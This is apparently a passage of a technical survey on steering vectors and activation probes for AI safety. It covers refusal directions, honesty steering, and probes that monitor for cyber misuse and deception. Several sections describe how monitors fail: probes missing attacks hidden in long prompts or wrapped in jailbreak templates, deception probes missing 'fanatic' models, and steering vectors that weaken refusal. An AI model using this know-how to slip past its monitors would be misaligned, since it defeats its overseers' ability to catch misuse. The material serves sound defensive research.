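*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a less extreme case in successive versions of OLMo, an open model. The version trained only on example answers had nearly the same refusal directions as the final model, and both refused almost every harmful prompt in the test, but ablation stopped far fewer refusals in the earlier version. The table shows similar results for Llama, where the cosines were 0.995 and 0.992 but ablation stopped 71% and 54% of refusals.

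### Models with different activation spaces

Directions from two versions can be compared by cosine because fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so each entry of the activation keeps roughly the same meaning. The entries don't correspond in this way between two models trained from scratch. Their activations may also differ in length, which is why Shire and Kim could not test the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

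Researchers instead give both models the same texts and fit a map from one set of activations to the other:

h_B ≈ Wh_A + c

A difference between two activations in model A then corresponds to W times that difference in model B, because the offset c cancels. One can compare the mapped direction with model B's own direction, or use it to steer model B. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used this method to transfer steering vectors from small models to larger ones. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), mapped vectors for switching the output language worked well for some languages but not for others.

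Whether a direction survives depends heavily on the map used between the models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) carried refusal directions between models using only a rotation. With raw activations, the mapped directions had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 with the receiving models' own directions, and ablating them hardly affected refusal. Rescaling the activation entries to equal variance raised the cosine to 0.998 for Falcon-Mamba, a model that isn't a transformer. The rotation fitted to raw activations had mostly matched the few dimensions with the largest variance.

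A flexible map can overstate the agreement between the two refusal directions, because it can learn to line them up if the texts used to fit it include both harmful and harmless requests. *PRISM* (2026) avoids this by fitting the map on harmless texts only.

Researchers could compare two models without mapping one's activations onto the other's by scoring the same harmful requests with each model's own probe and correlating the two lists of scores. Qian and colleagues made a similar comparison for image-recognition networks and monkeys.

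## Steering with a single vector

Suppose that honesty has two perpendicular components inside a model, one for not inventing facts and one for admitting mistakes. A researcher collects pairs of honest and dishonest answers. In 80% of the pairs, the answers differ by one unit of the facts component, and in the other 20% by one unit of the mistakes component. The difference in means is then

v = 0.8 × facts + 0.2 × mistakes

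Adding v moves the facts component four times as far as the mistakes component. Moving the mistakes component by one unit requires adding 5v, which also moves the facts component by four units. Such a large push may make the text incoherent. The cosine between v and the facts component is 0.8/√0.68, or about 0.97, so v looks almost exactly like a facts vector.

Using equal numbers of both kinds of pair helps only if the components differ by similar amounts. If honest and dishonest answers about facts were three units apart, a balanced dataset would still give a ratio of three to one. The change in behaviour may not match these ratios, because later layers may respond more strongly to one component than to the other.

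### The parts of an "unsafe" vector

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, found a mixture of this kind in vectors computed from unsafe and safe answers. They matched each activation from an unsafe answer with the most similar one from a safe answer and subtracted the two. They trained a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 16 directions, then used language models to select the directions with distinct and recognisable effects. This left four to seven for each combination of model and layer. Some of these directions concerned topics such as computer intrusion, disinformation or emotional manipulation.

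To compare these directions with the ordinary difference in means, a judge named the main concept that steering had added to each of 128 answers. At one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the concepts named for a single direction had an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for the difference in means. The separate directions were also more consistent on average in two of the other three combinations of model and layer. In the exception, a layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference in means produced text almost exclusively about cyberattacks because one component dominated the average, as the facts component does in the example above.

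Other components partly cancelled each other out. In both models, one direction made the model describe requests as illegal, even though the direction came from the unsafe answers. This cancellation may explain why adding the average vector usually didn't make the models less safe.

These directions, like those for different categories of harm, may differ in topic rather than in harmfulness. Their number also depends on the size of the autoencoder and on the judges. In a control experiment, the judges' selection accounted for part of the improvement in consistency.

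### Granularity

Even for one concept, the best direction may change from question to question. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured this for 20 concepts in three models. Most of the concepts concern style or subject, such as humour or the sea, but they include sycophancy, evil and "hallucinating" (confidently making up facts). For each concept, the researchers combined five pairs of opposite instructions with 100 questions, giving 500 difference vectors at every layer.

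They defined granularity as

G = γ / A

where A is the average cosine between all pairs of these vectors and γ is the average for pairs that share a question. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, G is 1.2. A value well above 1 means that different instructions agree on a direction for each question, but this direction varies between questions. A value below 1 means that vectors for the same question agree less than vectors in general, so the instructions' wording has a large effect. A low G can therefore come from inconsistent instructions as well as from a stable concept.

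Robertson and colleagues also scaled each vector to length 1 and divided the variation among the vectors into three parts. On average, 42% came from the question, 16% from the instructions, and 42% from particular combinations of the two. They interpret the 42% from the question as differences in how a concept manifests across contexts, which no single vector can fully represent.

The 42% is a share of the variation around the average vector, not of the vectors themselves. For vectors of length 1, the variation is about 1 − A. If A were 0.8, the question would account for 42% of 0.2, or about 8% of the vectors' squared length. The 42% also includes some noise, because each question's average uses only five vectors. Even if the question had no effect of its own, its share would be about a quarter of the share from particular combinations, so noise accounts for about 10 of the 42 percentage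 points.

Robertson and colleagues then searched for the best layer and strength for steering. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by averaging how strongly the answers expressed the concept and how coherent they were.

| Concept | Gemma 3 27B: granularity / best score | Llama 3.3 70B: granularity / best score |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 0.73 / 91.3 | 1.00 / 84.6 |
| Sycophantic | 0.97 / 84.8 | 1.06 / 67.6 |
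| Evil | 1.02 / 79.8 | 1.19 / 59.9 |

A perfectly coherent answer that doesn't express the concept at all scores 50, so 59.9 is a weak result. Across all concepts and models, granularity correlated with the best score at −0.46. One vector therefore tends to work better when the difference vectors agree across questions, but there are many exceptions.

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful vector often exists even where earlier studies reported failure, and that those studies missed it because they tested only one or a few layers and strengths. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest A came within 5% of the best score after an average of 8.2 trials, down from 13.7.

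Almost any of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions made models refuse more requests of every kind, so the fact that directions vary doesn't by itself rule out controlling a model with one vector.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Suppose that later layers use only the first entry of a two-entry activation. Adding (2, 0) then has exactly the same effect as adding (2, 5), although the cosine between these vectors is only 0.37. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this point. For a small push αv, the model's scores for possible next words change by approximately αJv, where J records how sensitive those scores are to each entry of the activation. If some vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

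J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same output as v, and no test of behaviour can show which of them represents the concept.

The proof covers only small pushes and assumes that directions without any effect exist. J also changes with the prompt, so u would need to have no effect whatever the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from how much activations vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions varied appreciably. But pushing along a direction can have a large effect even if activations hardly vary along it, and they acknowledge that they didn't check for this.

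They also tested the idea on five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, by adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. The average trait scores, which came from classifiers, changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. But when the added vectors were as long as the steering vector, they changed the model's scores for possible next words by 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The model's output therefore changed, although the classifiers barely detected it.

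Truthfulness was less stable in one further test, where the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to a noisy classifier, but extra noise would normally shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

The experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does, namely that quite different vectors can have similar effects on a trait. This is still enough to show that a vector can steer honesty without being the model's own representation of it.

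### Spillover between safety concepts

Vectors with the same effect on their target can affect other behaviour differently. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects for five steering methods in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered harmfulness, hallucination and bias, and tested each steered model on 17 datasets that also covered social behaviour, reasoning, factual honesty, and moral and political judgement.

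Their measure, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change in score on the datasets outside the target. If four scores change by 0, 0, 6 and −8 points, entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes an unintended improvement count as much as an equal loss.

Reasoning changed by less than 2% on this measure. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviour, which included sycophancy and attempts to prolong conversations. Average changes reached over 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other models, and one social-behaviour score worsened by 76%.

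The side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. In Llama, two methods reduced claims without any factual basis, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. The side effects therefore depend on the vector and how it is applied, so they aren't evidence of a fixed relationship between two concepts.

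Siu and colleagues also divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement. For bias, this ratio exceeded 1 for 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model, compared with only two for hallucination.

### Ordinary vectors that weaken refusal

A vector for a seemingly unrelated trait can also change how well a model resists jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) reports that steering raised jailbreak success by up to 57% and lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour and the direction of steering. The paper attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. If r is a refusal direction, adding a steering vector v scaled by α changes the activation's dot product with r by α(v·r), so steering weakens the refusal signal when α(v·r) is negative.

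This explanation suggests removing the part of v that lies along r. When Li and colleagues did so, safety improved but didn't fully recover. One reason may be that other directions also affect refusal, as the work on concept cones found.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead trained a direction to remove from each steering vector. They trained it to make the model refuse harmful requests, while limiting both changes to the vector's intended effect and new refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives average jailbreak success rates.

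| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. Much of the damage to safety could therefore be separated from the intended change in behaviour. The training also rewarded refusing more often than the original model did, which helps explain why both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering.

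Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight dimensions from a single vector, and concluded that removing one dimension gave the best balance. This comparison can't show how many dimensions the harmful part has, because removing a subspace from a fixed vector v subtracts a single vector p, the projection of v onto that subspace. Removing only the direction of p gives exactly the same result. The differences they observed must therefore come from the training procedure.

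### Steering with more than one direction

A subspace allows a concept to vary in several ways. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared subspaces with single directions for concepts such as animals, countries and days of the week. They described a concept by a central point b and several directions l₁, l₂ and so on, drew random points

s = b + q₁l₁ + q₂l₂ + …

and moved the model's activation part of the way towards each point. Their score, which has a maximum of 2, combines relevance, fluency, following the instruction, and the variety of examples in the output.

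In Gemma 3 1B, the two single-direction methods scored 0.68 and 1.04, while subspaces with a central point, which the single directions lacked, scored 1.54 to 1.59. Random points drawn evenly in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, and using 16 dimensions instead of one usually made little difference. Much of the gain in that model therefore came from locating the concept's activations. Random points worked much less well in the three larger models, where prompting generally beat all the steering methods.

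These concepts also differ from most safety concepts. A vector for animals that always produces "dog" doesn't cover the concept, but refusal doesn't need similar variety. Appapogu and colleagues say that a single direction is often enough for refusal, though they didn't test this.

Conceptors keep many directions at once. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, computed a matrix from activations on texts about a concept. Along each principal direction, the matrix multiplies an activation by

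σ / (σ + c)

where σ is the average squared activation along that direction and c is a constant. With c = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its strength, while one with σ = 0.25 keeps 20%.

On 500 new prompts, Gemma 2 2B's answers moved towards the target sentiment 68% of the time with a conceptor and 56% with either vector method. The advantage was smaller for political leaning and depression, at 2 to 9 percentage points across two models. Conceptors produced runaway, repetitive outputs in 13% of settings, compared with 30% and 58% for the two vector methods. A stronger version of the conceptor method, which replaced the activation outright, did so in 38% of settings.

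Neither vector method used the usual difference between opposite examples, so the comparison doesn't show that conceptors beat ordinary steering. The researchers trained each conceptor on both positive and negative texts to represent sentiment in general. An honesty conceptor trained the same way on honest and dishonest texts would not inherently steer the model toward honesty. A conceptor also takes far more storage than a vector, since its matrix has 16.8 million numbers for activations with 4,096 entries.

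Splitting a vector into parts, as Hiramatsu and colleagues did, lets an engineer leave out an unwanted part. Their method used 8,192 texts of each kind and several rounds of judging by language models, and someone still has to decide which parts to keep. An engineer can also use separate vectors for separate domains, but must then know which one a conversation needs. Domain-specific truth vectors slightly favoured correct answers, whereas a general one slightly favoured incorrect answers, and separate sycophancy vectors could change praise without changing agreement much.

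Conditional steering applies a vector only to prompts that resemble its target. Siu and colleagues found that this reduced side effects, often without making steering less effective. The method worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones. Even with the condition, steering Llama against hallucination made it more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

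### The case for one honesty vector

A single vector takes little compute to find, takes little memory to store, and is easy to remove. Venkatesh and Kurapath used only 50 pairs of prompts for each trait, including truthfulness, and report that steering moved the traits in the intended direction. Zou and colleagues had already used vectors to control honesty. Hiramatsu and colleagues describe Inference-Time Intervention, which also made models more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens.

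*SteeringSafety* reports that two single-vector methods improved Llama's accuracy on factual questions by 50% relative to the unsteered model. In Gemma, conditional steering with a difference-in-means direction reduced hallucinations by 54.5% on questions whose source texts contradicted each other. However, steering had little effect on invented facts in Gemma or Qwen.

Most of these tests concern false or unsupported statements, so a vector that does well on them may improve accuracy without making the model less likely to lie. The vector might also make the model answer less often, so a good test would also count the correct answers the model stops giving. Robertson and colleagues got their strong results for the hallucinating vector by making models fabricate more, and steering in the opposite direction may not improve truthfulness as much.

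The tests also leave out most other forms of dishonesty. In the 80-to-20 example, the vector would pass a test on factual questions even if the model admitted its mistakes hardly more often than before. A more informative experiment would apply one honesty vector at a fixed strength and separately count invented facts, misleading omissions, false denials of knowledge and concealed mistakes. If all four fell by similar proportions and general accuracy stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that one vector is enough to steer honesty.

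## Monitoring with a single probe

Suppose a company tests a single probe for detecting dishonest answers, and the probe catches 95% of invented facts but only 10% of concealed mistakes. If 90% of the dishonest answers in the test are invented facts and the rest are concealed mistakes, the probe catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5% of them. With equal numbers of both, it catches 52.5%. Neither figure shows that the probe misses 90% of concealed mistakes, and the company may consider 86.5% good enough to deploy it.

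A high overall AUROC can also hide poor detection of a rare kind of dishonesty. When a test compares every kind of dishonesty with the same honest answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. If 90% of the dishonest answers are invented facts and 10% are concealed mistakes, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on the first and 0.60 on the second has an overall AUROC of 0.95.

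An obvious remedy is to train a separate probe for each subtype and raise an alarm if any of them crosses its threshold. But if five probes each flag 1% of harmless cases, independently of one another, the share of harmless cases that raise at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Bringing the total back to 1% requires a higher threshold, so that each probe flags only about 0.2% of harmless cases. If harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means three units apart, the higher threshold lowers each probe's detection rate from 75% to 55%. The detection rate would fall less if the probes tended to raise false alarms on the same cases.

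### Long prompts to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The table compares four probes against Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
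|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.4% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Window probe | 2.6% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack but had a weighted error of only 6.2%, partly because that error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

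The long attacks hide a harmful request among whole repositories of code. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the tokens being averaged. Averaging alone could mask a request that the probe detects well, so the failure doesn't show that long attacks involve a different component of harmfulness.

The window probe instead computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data worked about as well, but training then took 22 times as much compute. One probe that used the highest score of any single token missed no long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

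No classifier was best on every kind of attack. The window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

### Probes that read only the last token

Reading only the last token of a prompt avoids averaging, but it works only if the probe can still read enough information about the earlier text there. Doda found that it often can't when a jailbreak surrounds the harmful request. The table shows how many harmful requests the probes missed with and without a jailbreak, and how many of XSTest's harmless lookalikes they flagged.

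| Model | Plain requests missed | Jailbreaks missed | Lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flag many harmless prompts. Letting the probes use up to 1,024 dimensions instead of 64 didn't reliably help, and in OLMo the share of missed jailbreaks rose to 44.3%.

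Doda then modelled how activations typically change from token to token in harmful and harmless prompts, and classified each new prompt by which pattern it fitted better. This missed 2% to 3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the lookalikes. The jailbreaks came from a fixed set of templates, so the method may have partly detected unusual prompts rather than harmful ones. Testing it on harmless requests in the same templates would show how much the templates affected the results.

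### Cyber misuse in long conversations

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, trained to detect both harmful requests and harmful help from the model. The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a memory at each token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. Its training data had a separate label for each request, action or explanation instead of one label for the whole conversation.

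The researchers set the thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations would be flagged. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds, because the probe also flagged more harmless segments (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The probe's main advantage was in locating the harm within a conversation, since the two methods caught similar shares of harmful conversations as a whole (94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3).

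The same thresholds gave very different results depending on where the conversations came from:

| Source | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 89.8% | 19.3% |

The 19.3% is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. But the probe missed more harmful conversations and flagged more harmless ones on the deployment data than on the synthetic data. A new threshold could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so a shift in the scores alone doesn't explain the increase in errors.

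On isolated requests, the probe had a higher AUROC than Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers. But all three did better than the probe when Alfano and colleagues considered only false-alarm rates below 10%, which is usually the range that matters for an alarm.

They also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the rate of successful, undetected attacks from 8.3% to 0.6%, although at least one attack still succeeded undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

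### Liars and fanatics

A probe can measure its concept accurately and still miss a danger that comes from something else. Haralambiev (2026) applies this argument to deception in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. A "liar" is a model that represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, which creates a conflict in its activations that a probe might detect. A "fanatic" behaves just as harmfully but represents its behaviour as good, so it has no such conflict.

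In psychometric terms, the probe's construct is deception, but the risk the company is worried about is harm. The two coincide only when a harmful model represents what it is doing as wrong. A deception probe that doesn't flag a fanatical model, one that represents its harmful actions as right, is working correctly, just as a lie detector is when it doesn't flag an honest mistake.

To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to be hostile whenever users raised one ordinary topic. One version, the liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user. The probe came from a method Anthropic published in 2024, which contrasts activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model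 at the last token of the prompt.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The paper emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe rarely flagged the fanatic. But at those layers it flagged the original model, which was never hostile, more often than the fanatic. At other layers it flagged the fanatic most of the time. Better evidence for Haralambiev's claim is that the probe didn't clearly separate the fanatic from the original model at any layer. Timing could explain this, though, because at that token the liar is about to write a hostile reply and the fanatic is about to write a justification.

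A second probe, which read the activations after the justification, always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If a belief that hostility is good had removed the conflict, changing the wording shouldn't have brought it back. The fanatic's own text also scored 10.05 on a scale where the deceptive examples averaged 0 and the honest ones 1, so its activations were far outside the range of the examples rather than close to the honest ones. Results were similar in Gemma 3 4B. Haralambiev doesn't claim that any of these models is really misaligned.

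The paper also offers a proof that assumes the harmful behaviour depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict from the prompt alone when the model will cause harm. Haralambiev extends this conclusion to probes. But a model that acts on such a function must have the key in its weights, and its activations must contain the function's output by the time it acts, so a probe might read the output there. In the experiment, the trigger was a topic, which a text classifier could recognise.

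The conceptual argument doesn't depend on the proof, but the experiments are weak evidence that training produces fanatics. Some misbehaviour does seem to leave a signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal when models cheat to obtain rewards. A company worried about harm should still monitor requests and actions for it rather than rely on a deception probe alone.

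### Broad probes, targeted probes and text classifiers

A single broadly trained probe has one threshold and one false-alarm rate to control. It can work well even if the concept it detects has several components, as the FIBS probes and the mixed sycophancy probe did, but its training data must cover those components. Targeted probes make each component visible, but each probe needs its own labelled examples, which may be rare.

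*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) stud
ies how to train probes with only one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. Doubling the number of positive examples by adding ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. The larger negative sets also slightly reduced detection of a different kind of spam, so a probe trained this way may not recognise new variants of a rare subtype.

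Companies often combine probes with text classifiers to save computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and added almost no computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a language model that reviews activity. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error estimates were imprecise. They also report a combination that had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

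A text classifier that checks only the answers a probe flags can't catch the ones the probe misses. If it recognises 90% of the dishonest answers it receives from the probe in the opening example, the pair catches 85.5% of invented facts and only 9% of concealed mistakes. The probe's threshold can be lower in such a system, because a false alarm leads only to a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses this to flag more traffic at the first stage without refusing too many requests.

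This also makes several targeted probes more practical. If five probes together flag 4.9% of harmless cases and the text classifier clears 90% of those, the final false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. Sending the text classifier a random sample of the unflagged cases would help find subtypes that no probe was trained to detect.

### What a validation report should contain

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that an alarm will catch anything at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used probes to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. If those cases were independent, its true detection rate was probably below 8%. Another probe's threshold was meant to allow 10% false alarms, but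 the actual rate was 18.7%.

The AUROC of 0.92 came from comparing single attempts by the agent. The alarm covered ten attempts at each task and used the highest score, so a harmless task had ten chances to set it off. If the attempts were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 40% of harmless tasks would raise an alarm. A report should therefore state whether its rates apply to messages, attempts or whole conversations.

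It should also include the following results, with the number of cases behind each:

| Result | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Detection rate for each subtype | The probe misses a component of the concept |
| False-alarm rate for each source of harmless text | The threshold suits only some users |
| Both rates for each language and model version | Scores have shifted or the direction has changed |
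| Both rates for short and long prompts | Averaging or the choice of token hides the harm |
| AUROC for each of these groups | A new threshold would not be enough |

Detection and false-alarm rates should be measured at the threshold the company will use, and that threshold should be chosen without looking at the test results. At least one test should use a subtype of misuse that was left out of the training data, since new kinds of misuse will appear after deployment.

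A frozen probe can become unreliable when the model is updated. *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests one reason. Only 12 of the 100 features that contributed most to a truth probe's direction were also among the 100 that the model's answers were most sensitive to. An update could therefore change the answers without changing the probe's score much, or change the score without changing the answers much.

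Gao shows that setting a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a limit of 1%. Similarly, a probe must catch 59 out of 59 harmful cases to show with the same confidence that it detects at least 95% of such cases. Testing every combination of five subtypes, eight languages and two model versions this way would take 4,720 harmful examples. A company that can't collect that many should report which combinations it hasn't tested, instead of reporting only an average.
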